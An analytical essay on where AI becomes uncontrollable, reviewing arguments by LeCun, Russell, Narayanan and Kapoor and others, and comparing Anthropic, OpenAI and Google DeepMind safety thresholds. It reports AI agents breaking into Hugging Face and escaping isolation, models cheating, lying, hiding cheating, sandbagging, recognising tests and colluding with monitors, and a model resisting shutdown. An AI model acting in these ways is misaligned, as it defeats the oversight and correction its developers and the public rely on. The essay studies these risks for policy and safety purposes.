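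Stuart Russell replied in a public exchange on Facebook that a robot told to fetch coffee, like Omohundro's chess robot, has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. I think this answer concedes that the wrong goal could make a machine resist its owners, and relies on engineers not to choose one.

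LeCun describes a design he calls objective-driven AI in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later talks. It would work roughly as follows.

1. The system turns its task into a cost, a number that falls as a predicted outcome gets closer to what the user asked for.
2. Designers add further costs that the system can't change, for instance a large one for injuring somebody. These are the guardrails.
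3. A world model predicts what each possible series of actions would lead to.
4. The system looks for the series with the lowest total cost, and only then acts.

A chatbot learns to refuse from examples, and a clever prompt can get around what it has learned. LeCun's system could not act without checking its plan against the guardrails. That would be an improvement, but the guardrails would be only as reliable as the system's predictions and its formula for harm. A system that searches through more plans is also more likely to find one that scores well because of a mistake in either. A better planner would therefore need more accurate guardrails, so capability would still matter.

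The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can shape a system's aims directly. They point out that developers can inspect a model's internals, rewire them, and run the model through the same situation 10,000 times with small changes, none of which an employer can do with an employee. They also think a model should pick up ordinary human values early, because young children do and because the text that models learn from is full of them. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic.

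Pope had already attacked the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares later relied on. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he won a $50,000 prize in 2023 for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its aims diverge from human ones. Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned in a lifetime. Evolution had no good way to do this. AI training doesn't have the same limit, because developers already train each model on huge amounts of accumulated human learning. This weakens the analogy as a reason to expect a sudden jump, but it does less to show that training will produce the intended aims.

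People can have full access to a model's numbers without understanding them. Like the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place, a model rewarded when users press a thumbs-up button might learn to seek button presses instead of the users' happiness, and its scores wouldn't show the difference until somebody found a way to get one without the other. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Byrnes's reply is also very optimistic about models not much smarter than the smartest people, but worries about systems far beyond that and can't tell which kind Belrose and Pope mean. If they mean only the weaker kind, someone who thinks the danger begins at superintelligence can agree with nearly everything they wrote.

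In December 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, tested whether GPT-4 would start a nuclear war to meet a goal. He gave it a function that would supposedly start one, asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that people were the main cause of them. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign. This is decent evidence that training can stop a model from committing an obvious atrocity. It doesn't show how an agent would behave if it worked for days and a small breach of its instructions would help it finish.

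Recent evidence on that kind of agent is less comforting. Christiano argues in his 2026 Hinton Lectures (published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. None of this requires a built-in drive. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the agents behind the summer's break-ins were "just trying to complete their goals".

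Even people who doubt that AI has motives of its own can accept this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering who claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but grants that they communicated in secret, broke instructions and covered up cheating. Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, but control can still fail if a system treats its restrictions as obstacles to an ordinary task.

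### Capability and power

Of the three claims, only the one about permissions and institutions would still hold if a highly capable system had bad aims. Narayanan and Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, made the fullest case for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

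1. Intelligence is not a single scale on which anyone can rank mice, people and machines, so "more intelligent than people" doesn't tell us what a machine could do to them.
2. What matters is power, the ability to change one's environment.
3. Human power has grown enormously although human biology has barely changed. The growth came from knowledge and tools. Next to people without technology, modern people are already "superintelligent", and AI is one more tool that adds to their power.
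4. Capability and power are therefore separate things. For people to lose control, a capable system must first gain a great deal of power, and must then use it against them.
5. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a capable enough system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on stopping it from gaining the power.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to limit an AI system's power. Engineers can give it only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, halt it automatically when it passes a safety limit, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor it. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a rival that skipped the approvals.

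Suppose an AI at a freight company makes 10,000 decisions a day and one employee can check 100 of them. Checking every decision would take 100 employees. If the company instead has one employee check a random 1%, and the AI makes one disastrous decision a day, the employee will find one about every 100 days. Checking 1% is therefore safe only if something else, such as a cap on the value of any one shipment, stops a bad decision from being disastrous.

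Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, make looser versions of the argument. Ng has pointed out that humanity has plenty of experience controlling things more powerful than any one person, such as companies and nation states. Li rejected both "doomerism" and "total utopian talk" on a panel with Hinton in August 2026, Egan reports. "Every tool is a double-edged sword," she said, and AI would do harm "if not wielded in the right way". She assumes that people will be in control of AI, which Hinton doubts.

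Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters most for control, because a system that could persuade people to give it access to a company's accounts would not need anyone's considered permission. Deception might also be enough to get that access. Egan reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that an Anthropic model had used fake identities to deceive real people without being asked to.

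### Will people withhold the power?

Competition may push people to hand over power, as it does Aguirre's chief executive, even if nothing else forces them to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect states to face similar pressure from rival states.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. A modern example they give is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. But a car crash is easy to trace to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media was different, because regulators were slow and nobody could clearly attribute the harm to the product. They also leave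 military AI out of their analysis, although the pressure to delegate may be strongest there.

Their case also relies on slow adoption, which gives institutions time to respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that gradual effects don't show that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

The other weakness is that a system can exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework had left them poorly prepared for this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they restated their thesis and wrote that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, but the agents in the OpenAI case were still under evaluation.

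Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed part of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They still see the incidents as mainly a security problem, and think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. In their view, developers would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given enough investment and suitable policy.

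*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from May 2025 with the subtitle "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They have not taken this back, but they now write that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest adequately in doing so. If the necessary effort rises with capability and the actual effort doesn't, control will fail at some capability level. That level would differ between companies and could change from year to year, but it would still be a danger point for a given company at a given time.

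"No capability level removes control" can therefore mean two things. It may mean that some arrangement could keep any system under control, however capable it is. That is easy to accept, since people could always leave the system switched off, but it isn't very reassuring. Or it may mean that companies and governments will make the necessary arrangements in time. This is the version that matters for policy, and what happened in the summer of 2026 is evidence against it, because a leading company didn't use methods that already existed.

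Whether people can recover afterwards also depends on the quality of the arrangements. Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, explains in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that to shut off a dangerous agent, somebody would have to trace the harm to the agent, locate the hardware it runs on and the people responsible, and have some means of forcing a shutdown. An agent in a foreign data centre could avoid a forced shutdown without being especially clever.

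### Losing control without crossing a special level

Kulveit and colleagues also deny that any special jump in capability determines whether people keep control of AI, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They think people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through ordinary, incremental improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever schemed or rebelled. Theirs is the most developed account of passive loss of control.

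They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems depend on people. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

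AI that did these jobs better and more cheaply would remove the need for people. Wages would fall, so people would have less influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue. An automated police force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system could also weaken the others. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their job, people would keep an income but come to depend on a government that no longer needed them.

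In the milder version, people stay rich and lose only their influence, which would make the loss hard to notice. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because every system could do what its owner asked while the overall result moved further from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

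Narayanan and Kapoor take this erosion seriously but think it is unlikely to be existential. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, so people would remain necessary. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. Skorburg also worries more about how people will rebuild work around AI than about a rebellion. AI's unreliability reassures him about takeover but not about these changes to work.

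The gradual account needs more capability than its name suggests, because AI has to be more cost-effective than people in almost every role, including soldier and civil servant. That is close to human-level AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues show that no sudden jump is necessary, but they don't show that people could lose control to systems that stayed as limited as today's. It also isn't clear that every version of the scenario counts as loss of control. If a few owners or officials still directed the machines, most people would be powerless, but the AI would be under somebody's control.

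### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Some critics think the search for a danger point serves the people who promote it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe influential figures in Silicon Valley whose alarming claims about AI bring attention, political power and venture capital. They also report the criticism that fear of a future catastrophe draws money and regulators' time away from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. The fear has reached politics, with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeating a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament in 2023.

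To see how well academics support such fears, Bareis and colleagues searched two scholarly databases in September 2024. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and analysed the remaining 81, with at least two of the three researchers reading each one. The papers contained bold claims with little support and often described AI as if it were a person. Some made the danger depend on AI becoming conscious or self-aware. The researchers' criticism is strongest for these papers, because nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, so a danger point defined that way would be useless. But the better arguments don't depend on consciousness, since Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it feels anything.

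The review is less informative about the other proposed danger points. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, while Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra published their best-known arguments online, as METR did with its tests. Their search also predates most of the experiments on replication and nearly all the companies' figures on research automation.

A motive for making a claim also doesn't show that the claim is false. Egan quotes Hinton's view that companies investing in AI have "a vested interest" in telling people it won't go rogue. Huang sells the chips those companies depend on. But a developer may also gain from making its product sound dangerously powerful, and might make it sound both dangerous and safe in the same year. These conflicting motives are a good reason to distrust a company's unsupported statements about where the danger begins, and to give more weight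 to tests that outsiders can repeat.

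## 2023 to 2026: the danger levels in company safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a policy names the abilities a developer worries about, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the extra safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches that threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The thresholds are better evidence of what companies believe than remarks on podcasts, because a company that sets one too low may have to delay its own products.

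A threshold can differ from the point at which AI becomes dangerous, though. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical levels where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took extra precautions, so reaching one doesn't mean that people are about to lose control. A cautious company would also set its thresholds below the level it fears. Companies can also rewrite their policies, and the first three to publish one (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have all done so.

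### From replication to research automation

The early policies treated autonomy as a danger in itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy ranked models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and a model could reach the third level by showing low-level autonomous abilities, including early signs of self-replication. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a category called "model autonomy". Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, listed autonomy alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

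OpenAI split up its category in April 2025, when it revised its framework for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards. It made autonomous replication and long-range autonomy "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not given High and Critical levels. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

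OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it might cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI argues that self-improvement could produce a rapid acceleration that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. It says its threat models for replication, or accounts of how it would lead to severe harm, are not yet mature enough.

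This is a fair reason, given the doubts about whether replication alone would lead to disaster. But ease of measurement would have counted in favour of replication, which evaluators had been testing since 2023. OpenAI also defines replication narrowly, excluding cases that depend on an ability from a tracked category, such as hacking, so it would presumably count much of what the agents did in the Palisade experiment as cybersecurity.

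Anthropic had already moved the same way in October 2024, when it introduced a threshold for autonomous AI research. Under the wording in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would meet the threshold if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which is roughly the combined growth of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. These are very different standards, and Anthropic made them separate levels in March 2025.

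Google DeepMind no longer has a separate domain for autonomy. It now groups research automation with misalignment, arguing that badly managed research automation could reduce society's ability to deal with AI risks of every kind. It still mentions escape, but only to note that protecting a model's weights from thieves also stops the model from taking them itself.

### Different levels for the same ability

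By 2026 all three companies had thresholds for AI research ability, but set them at different levels. The table covers only thresholds related to loss of control, not those for cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

| Company and date | Ability | Level | Required response | Declared reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | No known declaration |
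| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No known declaration |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and break the law, together causing severe harm | Make it a tracked category | No known declaration |
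| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI research, lower level (AI R&D-4) | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A written case that identifies the main misalignment risks and explains how Anthropic has reduced them | No; Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI research, higher level | Can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 | No known declaration |
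| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI research | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with 2018–2024 | Risk Reports covering all deployed models | No known declaration |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness | Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control if it took no extra precautions | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No known declaration |
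| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | AI research, acceleration | The model has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3 recommended, plus a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | No known declaration |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Security level 4 recommended, plus the same safety case | No known declaration |

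Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Higher levels on that scale protect against more capable attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

If AI tripled the pace of progress at a company, the company would pass Anthropic's 2026 level but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold test. It might still reach OpenAI's Critical level by having a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind gives no number. A tripling would probably count as "substantial", but a rise of 50% might too. The baselines also differ, because Anthropic compares with 2018–2024 and OpenAI with 2024 alone. If progress in 2024 was faster than the 2018–2024 average, the two levels are even further apart than "double" and "five times" suggest.

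The levels for automation also differ. Anthropic's 2025 level refers to an entry-level researcher, a much lower standard than Google DeepMind's, which refers to any research team at Google, including the best. Google DeepMind also requires the AI to do the work at a comparable cost or less. If a team costs $10 million a year, an AI system that could replace it for $100 million a year would not reach Google's level, though it might be well past Anthropic's. The condition makes sense for predicting an acceleration, since nobody would run millions of researchers at that price. But it also means that a model could reach Google's level because chips got cheaper, without becoming more capable.

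None of these levels requires superintelligence, or even AI that matches people at most jobs. OpenAI's explanation of its Critical level is close to Chan and colleagues' argument about oversight, and it cites risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself". The policies therefore support putting a danger point at research automation, and the companies that wrote them have a commercial interest in automating research. The policies give much less support to any particular figure for how much automation is dangerous.

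### A level for hiding from overseers

Google DeepMind has a lower threshold that concerns control more directly. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that in February 2025 the company's framework began to cover deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. When the next version came out in September, some models had already schemed and deceived people in tests, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) noted.

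The April 2026 version has a "tracked" level for this, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. It covers situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control.

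This wording makes the threshold depend partly on how good Google's tests are. A model could drop back below the threshold if a better test showed it was harmless, or stay below it by hiding its abilities from testers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The post also calls this level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

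When a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind can still accept the risk if the company's safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This threshold comes closer than the others to treating capability, propensity and opportunity as separate conditions. But a model able to deceive its overseers could also mislead them about its propensities.

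OpenAI's research categories include two similar abilities. One is sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly. The other is undermining safeguards, which a model could do, for example, by colluding with the AI models that monitor it or by planting weaknesses in safety code. If OpenAI finds the ability to undermine safeguards in a model that has reached High or Critical in any tracked category, it requires proof that the model's safeguards would still hold.

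### What happens at a threshold

As written, OpenAI's response to Critical self-improvement is the strictest of the three, because development has to stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards before release and before high-risk internal use, but explicitly not for further development. This difference matters less for a misaligned model that could sabotage its successor, because letting such a model work on AI research would presumably count as high-risk internal use, though Google would decide whether it does.

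Anthropic's policy has become less automatic. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, even though the threshold didn't require one.

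Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, built around published safety goals and reports on the risk from all its deployed models. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. He points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic stated more clearly that it could pause development even when the policy didn't require it.

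OpenAI has a similar clause about competitors. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Two models that reach the same threshold in different years can therefore face different safeguards because of what a rival released in between.

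OpenAI is known to have declared only one Critical threshold reached, the one for cybersecurity, which deals mainly with misuse. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside experts disagreed about whether a model had already crossed it. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't count, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended systems, and people can reasonably disagree about whether one spectacular attack shows that ability.

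OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a different model. In response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company continued some Astra training under the strictest security controls and kept a significant number of other tasks paused until they met the same standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical and described the safeguards for releasing it.

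Astra's rating provides little direct evidence about self-improvement or loss of control, and a person could misuse even a model that obeys every instruction. But the categories overlap. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the software that isolates and monitors it, damaging the company's ability to track every other risk.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it designated Astra under the 2025 version. In August 2026 it said that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. That November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would compare AI with the people who have to control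 it, whereas the Critical level for self-improvement compares research in one year with research in another.

### Measuring a speed-up from the inside

A company could find it very hard to tell whether it has crossed a threshold stated as a speed-up, even though such a threshold sounds precise. For example, a hypothetical company that needed 20 weeks to produce a new generation of model in 2024 and needs only 8 weeks in 2027 is progressing 2.5 times as fast. If its policy requires strong safeguards once AI has doubled the pace, the company has to work out how much of that speed-up came from AI.

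The company also has more chips and more staff than it had in 2024. If its analysts estimate that these alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, they would attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 to AI, which is below the company's threshold. If they estimate 1.1 instead, the speed-up from AI is about 2.3, which is above it. Nobody can rerun the three years without AI to check. The analysts must also decide what counts as a generation. If the new model is only half as big an improvement as earlier ones were, a full generation takes 16 weeks, and progress is 1.25 times as fast as in 2024.

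Each of these judgments could be honest, but the people making them work for a company that would have to slow down if they rated the danger level high. Outsiders can't see the records they would need to check the judgments.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a related ambiguity, because readers couldn't tell whether "doubling" referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) says that version 3.1 settled on the first meaning without significantly changing the policy's substance. The choice still matters, because the fourfold gain in output reported in Anthropic's staff poll, if real, would be well past a doubling of researchers' productivity.

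Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. OpenAI's fivefold test has to hold for "several months". If that means three months, the company would make about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before confirming that it had reached the danger level. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and offers the superhuman research-scientist agent as a leading one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks and that the framework doesn't explain what else an agent would need to qualify. The High level requires a similar judgment about how many tireless "research interns" are worth one mid-career engineer.

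Google DeepMind defends the use of internal evidence. When it assesses misuse risk, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up the kind of research Google does, so it treats its own rate of progress as a useful measurement. This is a good reason to collect the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone interpret it.

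The forum post reports that outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging, but that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. It proposes that independent bodies decide when a company has crossed the threshold. These bodies would still have to estimate how much the extra chips and staff had contributed, but their products wouldn't depend on the answer.

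## 2015 to 2026: what heads of AI companies have said about losing control

Heads of AI companies commit to less in essays and interviews than in written safety policies, but they say more about their fears. Some were worried before they had an AI product to sell. Sam Altman, for example, wrote two blog posts about the danger of AI in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

### From superhuman machines to superalignment

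In his first post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it was more likely to be indifferent than malicious, and might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and placed the danger at the same level of capability as Bostrom did. He gave no date, but thought it sloppy to assume the danger was far off. In the second post, he asked governments to regulate, and suggested that beyond some checkpoint self-improving software should need human intervention before each new round of improvement.

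Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and now runs xAI, said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon", but didn't say how capable AI would have to be to become uncontrollable. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans combined by about 2029, and in 2025 he argued that people were unlikely to remain in charge once AI vastly exceeded the sum of human intelligence. He seems to think that developers could make such a system friendly, but that no one could control it.

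Altman named a second, lower danger point in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that safety standards should include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Two months later, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Developers then mostly corrected models by having people rate the models' answers, but OpenAI warned in the announcement that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" and said superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

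The OpenAI team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run many copies of it, and have them work out how to control smarter AI. The plan makes sense only if people can control AI at about their own level, so it implies that the danger point is above that. Christiano and Cotra worried about large numbers of human-level systems, which the plan would have created on purpose. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

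### 2025: AI that trains its successor

By 2025 executives were talking less about a distant superintelligence and more about AI that improves AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who had called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017, wrote in July 2025 that Meta was seeing its systems begin to improve themselves. He expected superintelligence to bring new safety problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CBS in April 2025 that he worried about whether people could keep control of AI as it became more powerful and autonomous. He expected human-level AI in five to ten years. Neither man said at what capability level people might lose control.

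Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worried about a system that combined the abilities to improve itself, set its own goals and obtain its own resources. He thought such a system might exist in five to ten years. In December 2025 he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its makers' control.

Two Anthropic co-founders were more worried about timing. Jack Clark wrote in October 2025 that AI was not yet improving itself but was already improving "bits of the next AI", and that a system helping to design its successor might eventually have its own views on how the successor should turn out. In December Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He was optimistic about aligning AI up to human-level intelligence but concerned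 about what would happen beyond it. He said nobody knows where the process ends if a system as clever as its makers builds a cleverer one, which then builds another.

In Kaplan's view, control fails when people let the process run without them. AI must first be able to run it, but that ability alone does not cause the failure. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki took a similar position in a 2026 paper he wrote with Chan, Clark and others.

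### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written more than any other head of an AI company about the point at which AI becomes dangerous. His *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, starts by specifying the level of AI that worries him, which he calls "powerful AI". It has the following properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics.
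- It can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, including directing people and laboratory equipment.
- It works alone for hours, days or weeks on a task.
- It runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can cooperate.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine advising a head of state after 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in about 2027, each thinking ten times as fast as anyone else. At that speed, the country would do the thinking of 500 million people. That is more than Karnofsky's 300 million copies, which were only as able as ordinary skilled workers.

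Amodei thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He rejects two views about whether it would: that AI can't go wrong because developers train it to obey, and that training inevitably produces a desire for power. He thinks people who hold the second view mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

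Amodei expects trouble from stranger causes. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it was a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat in those tasks because doing so helped them understand the training environment. Both the problem and the solution would have been hard to predict from first principles, and Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of similar problems.

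He thinks these traps are particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful. A system can then do many more things, including hiding its actions, so developers can infer less from its earlier good behaviour. Safety tests are already losing some of their value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of them as tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it.

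This is a version of the treacherous turn that doesn't require the AI to plot, which makes it more plausible. But "more powerful than humans" could mean able to fool one tester, fool a company, or defeat a state that knows it is under attack. Amodei doesn't discuss the gaps between these levels, although they may matter more than any of the abilities in his definition.

Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, or much further off, and that the odds of coming through safely were good. Reviewers disagreed about the essay's tone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the remedies more valuable than the warnings. TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei caricatured people who were more worried than he was and avoided calling for sacrifices.

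### Agents that take over the internet

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still placed the worst danger in the future. He compared current models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies make them badly. He expected serious biological risks next and thought those from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". At a later stage, perhaps soon, he thought AI might be more like nuclear material and threaten humanity itself.

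In September, Amodei (2026) published a more urgent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The essay links to an open letter from AI company employees called *Pacing the Frontier*.

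The break-in did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about a swarm of agents that were equally misaligned and more capable. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, at least a hundred times Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control. It would still be bounded loss of control, unless nobody could ever clear the hijacked computers.

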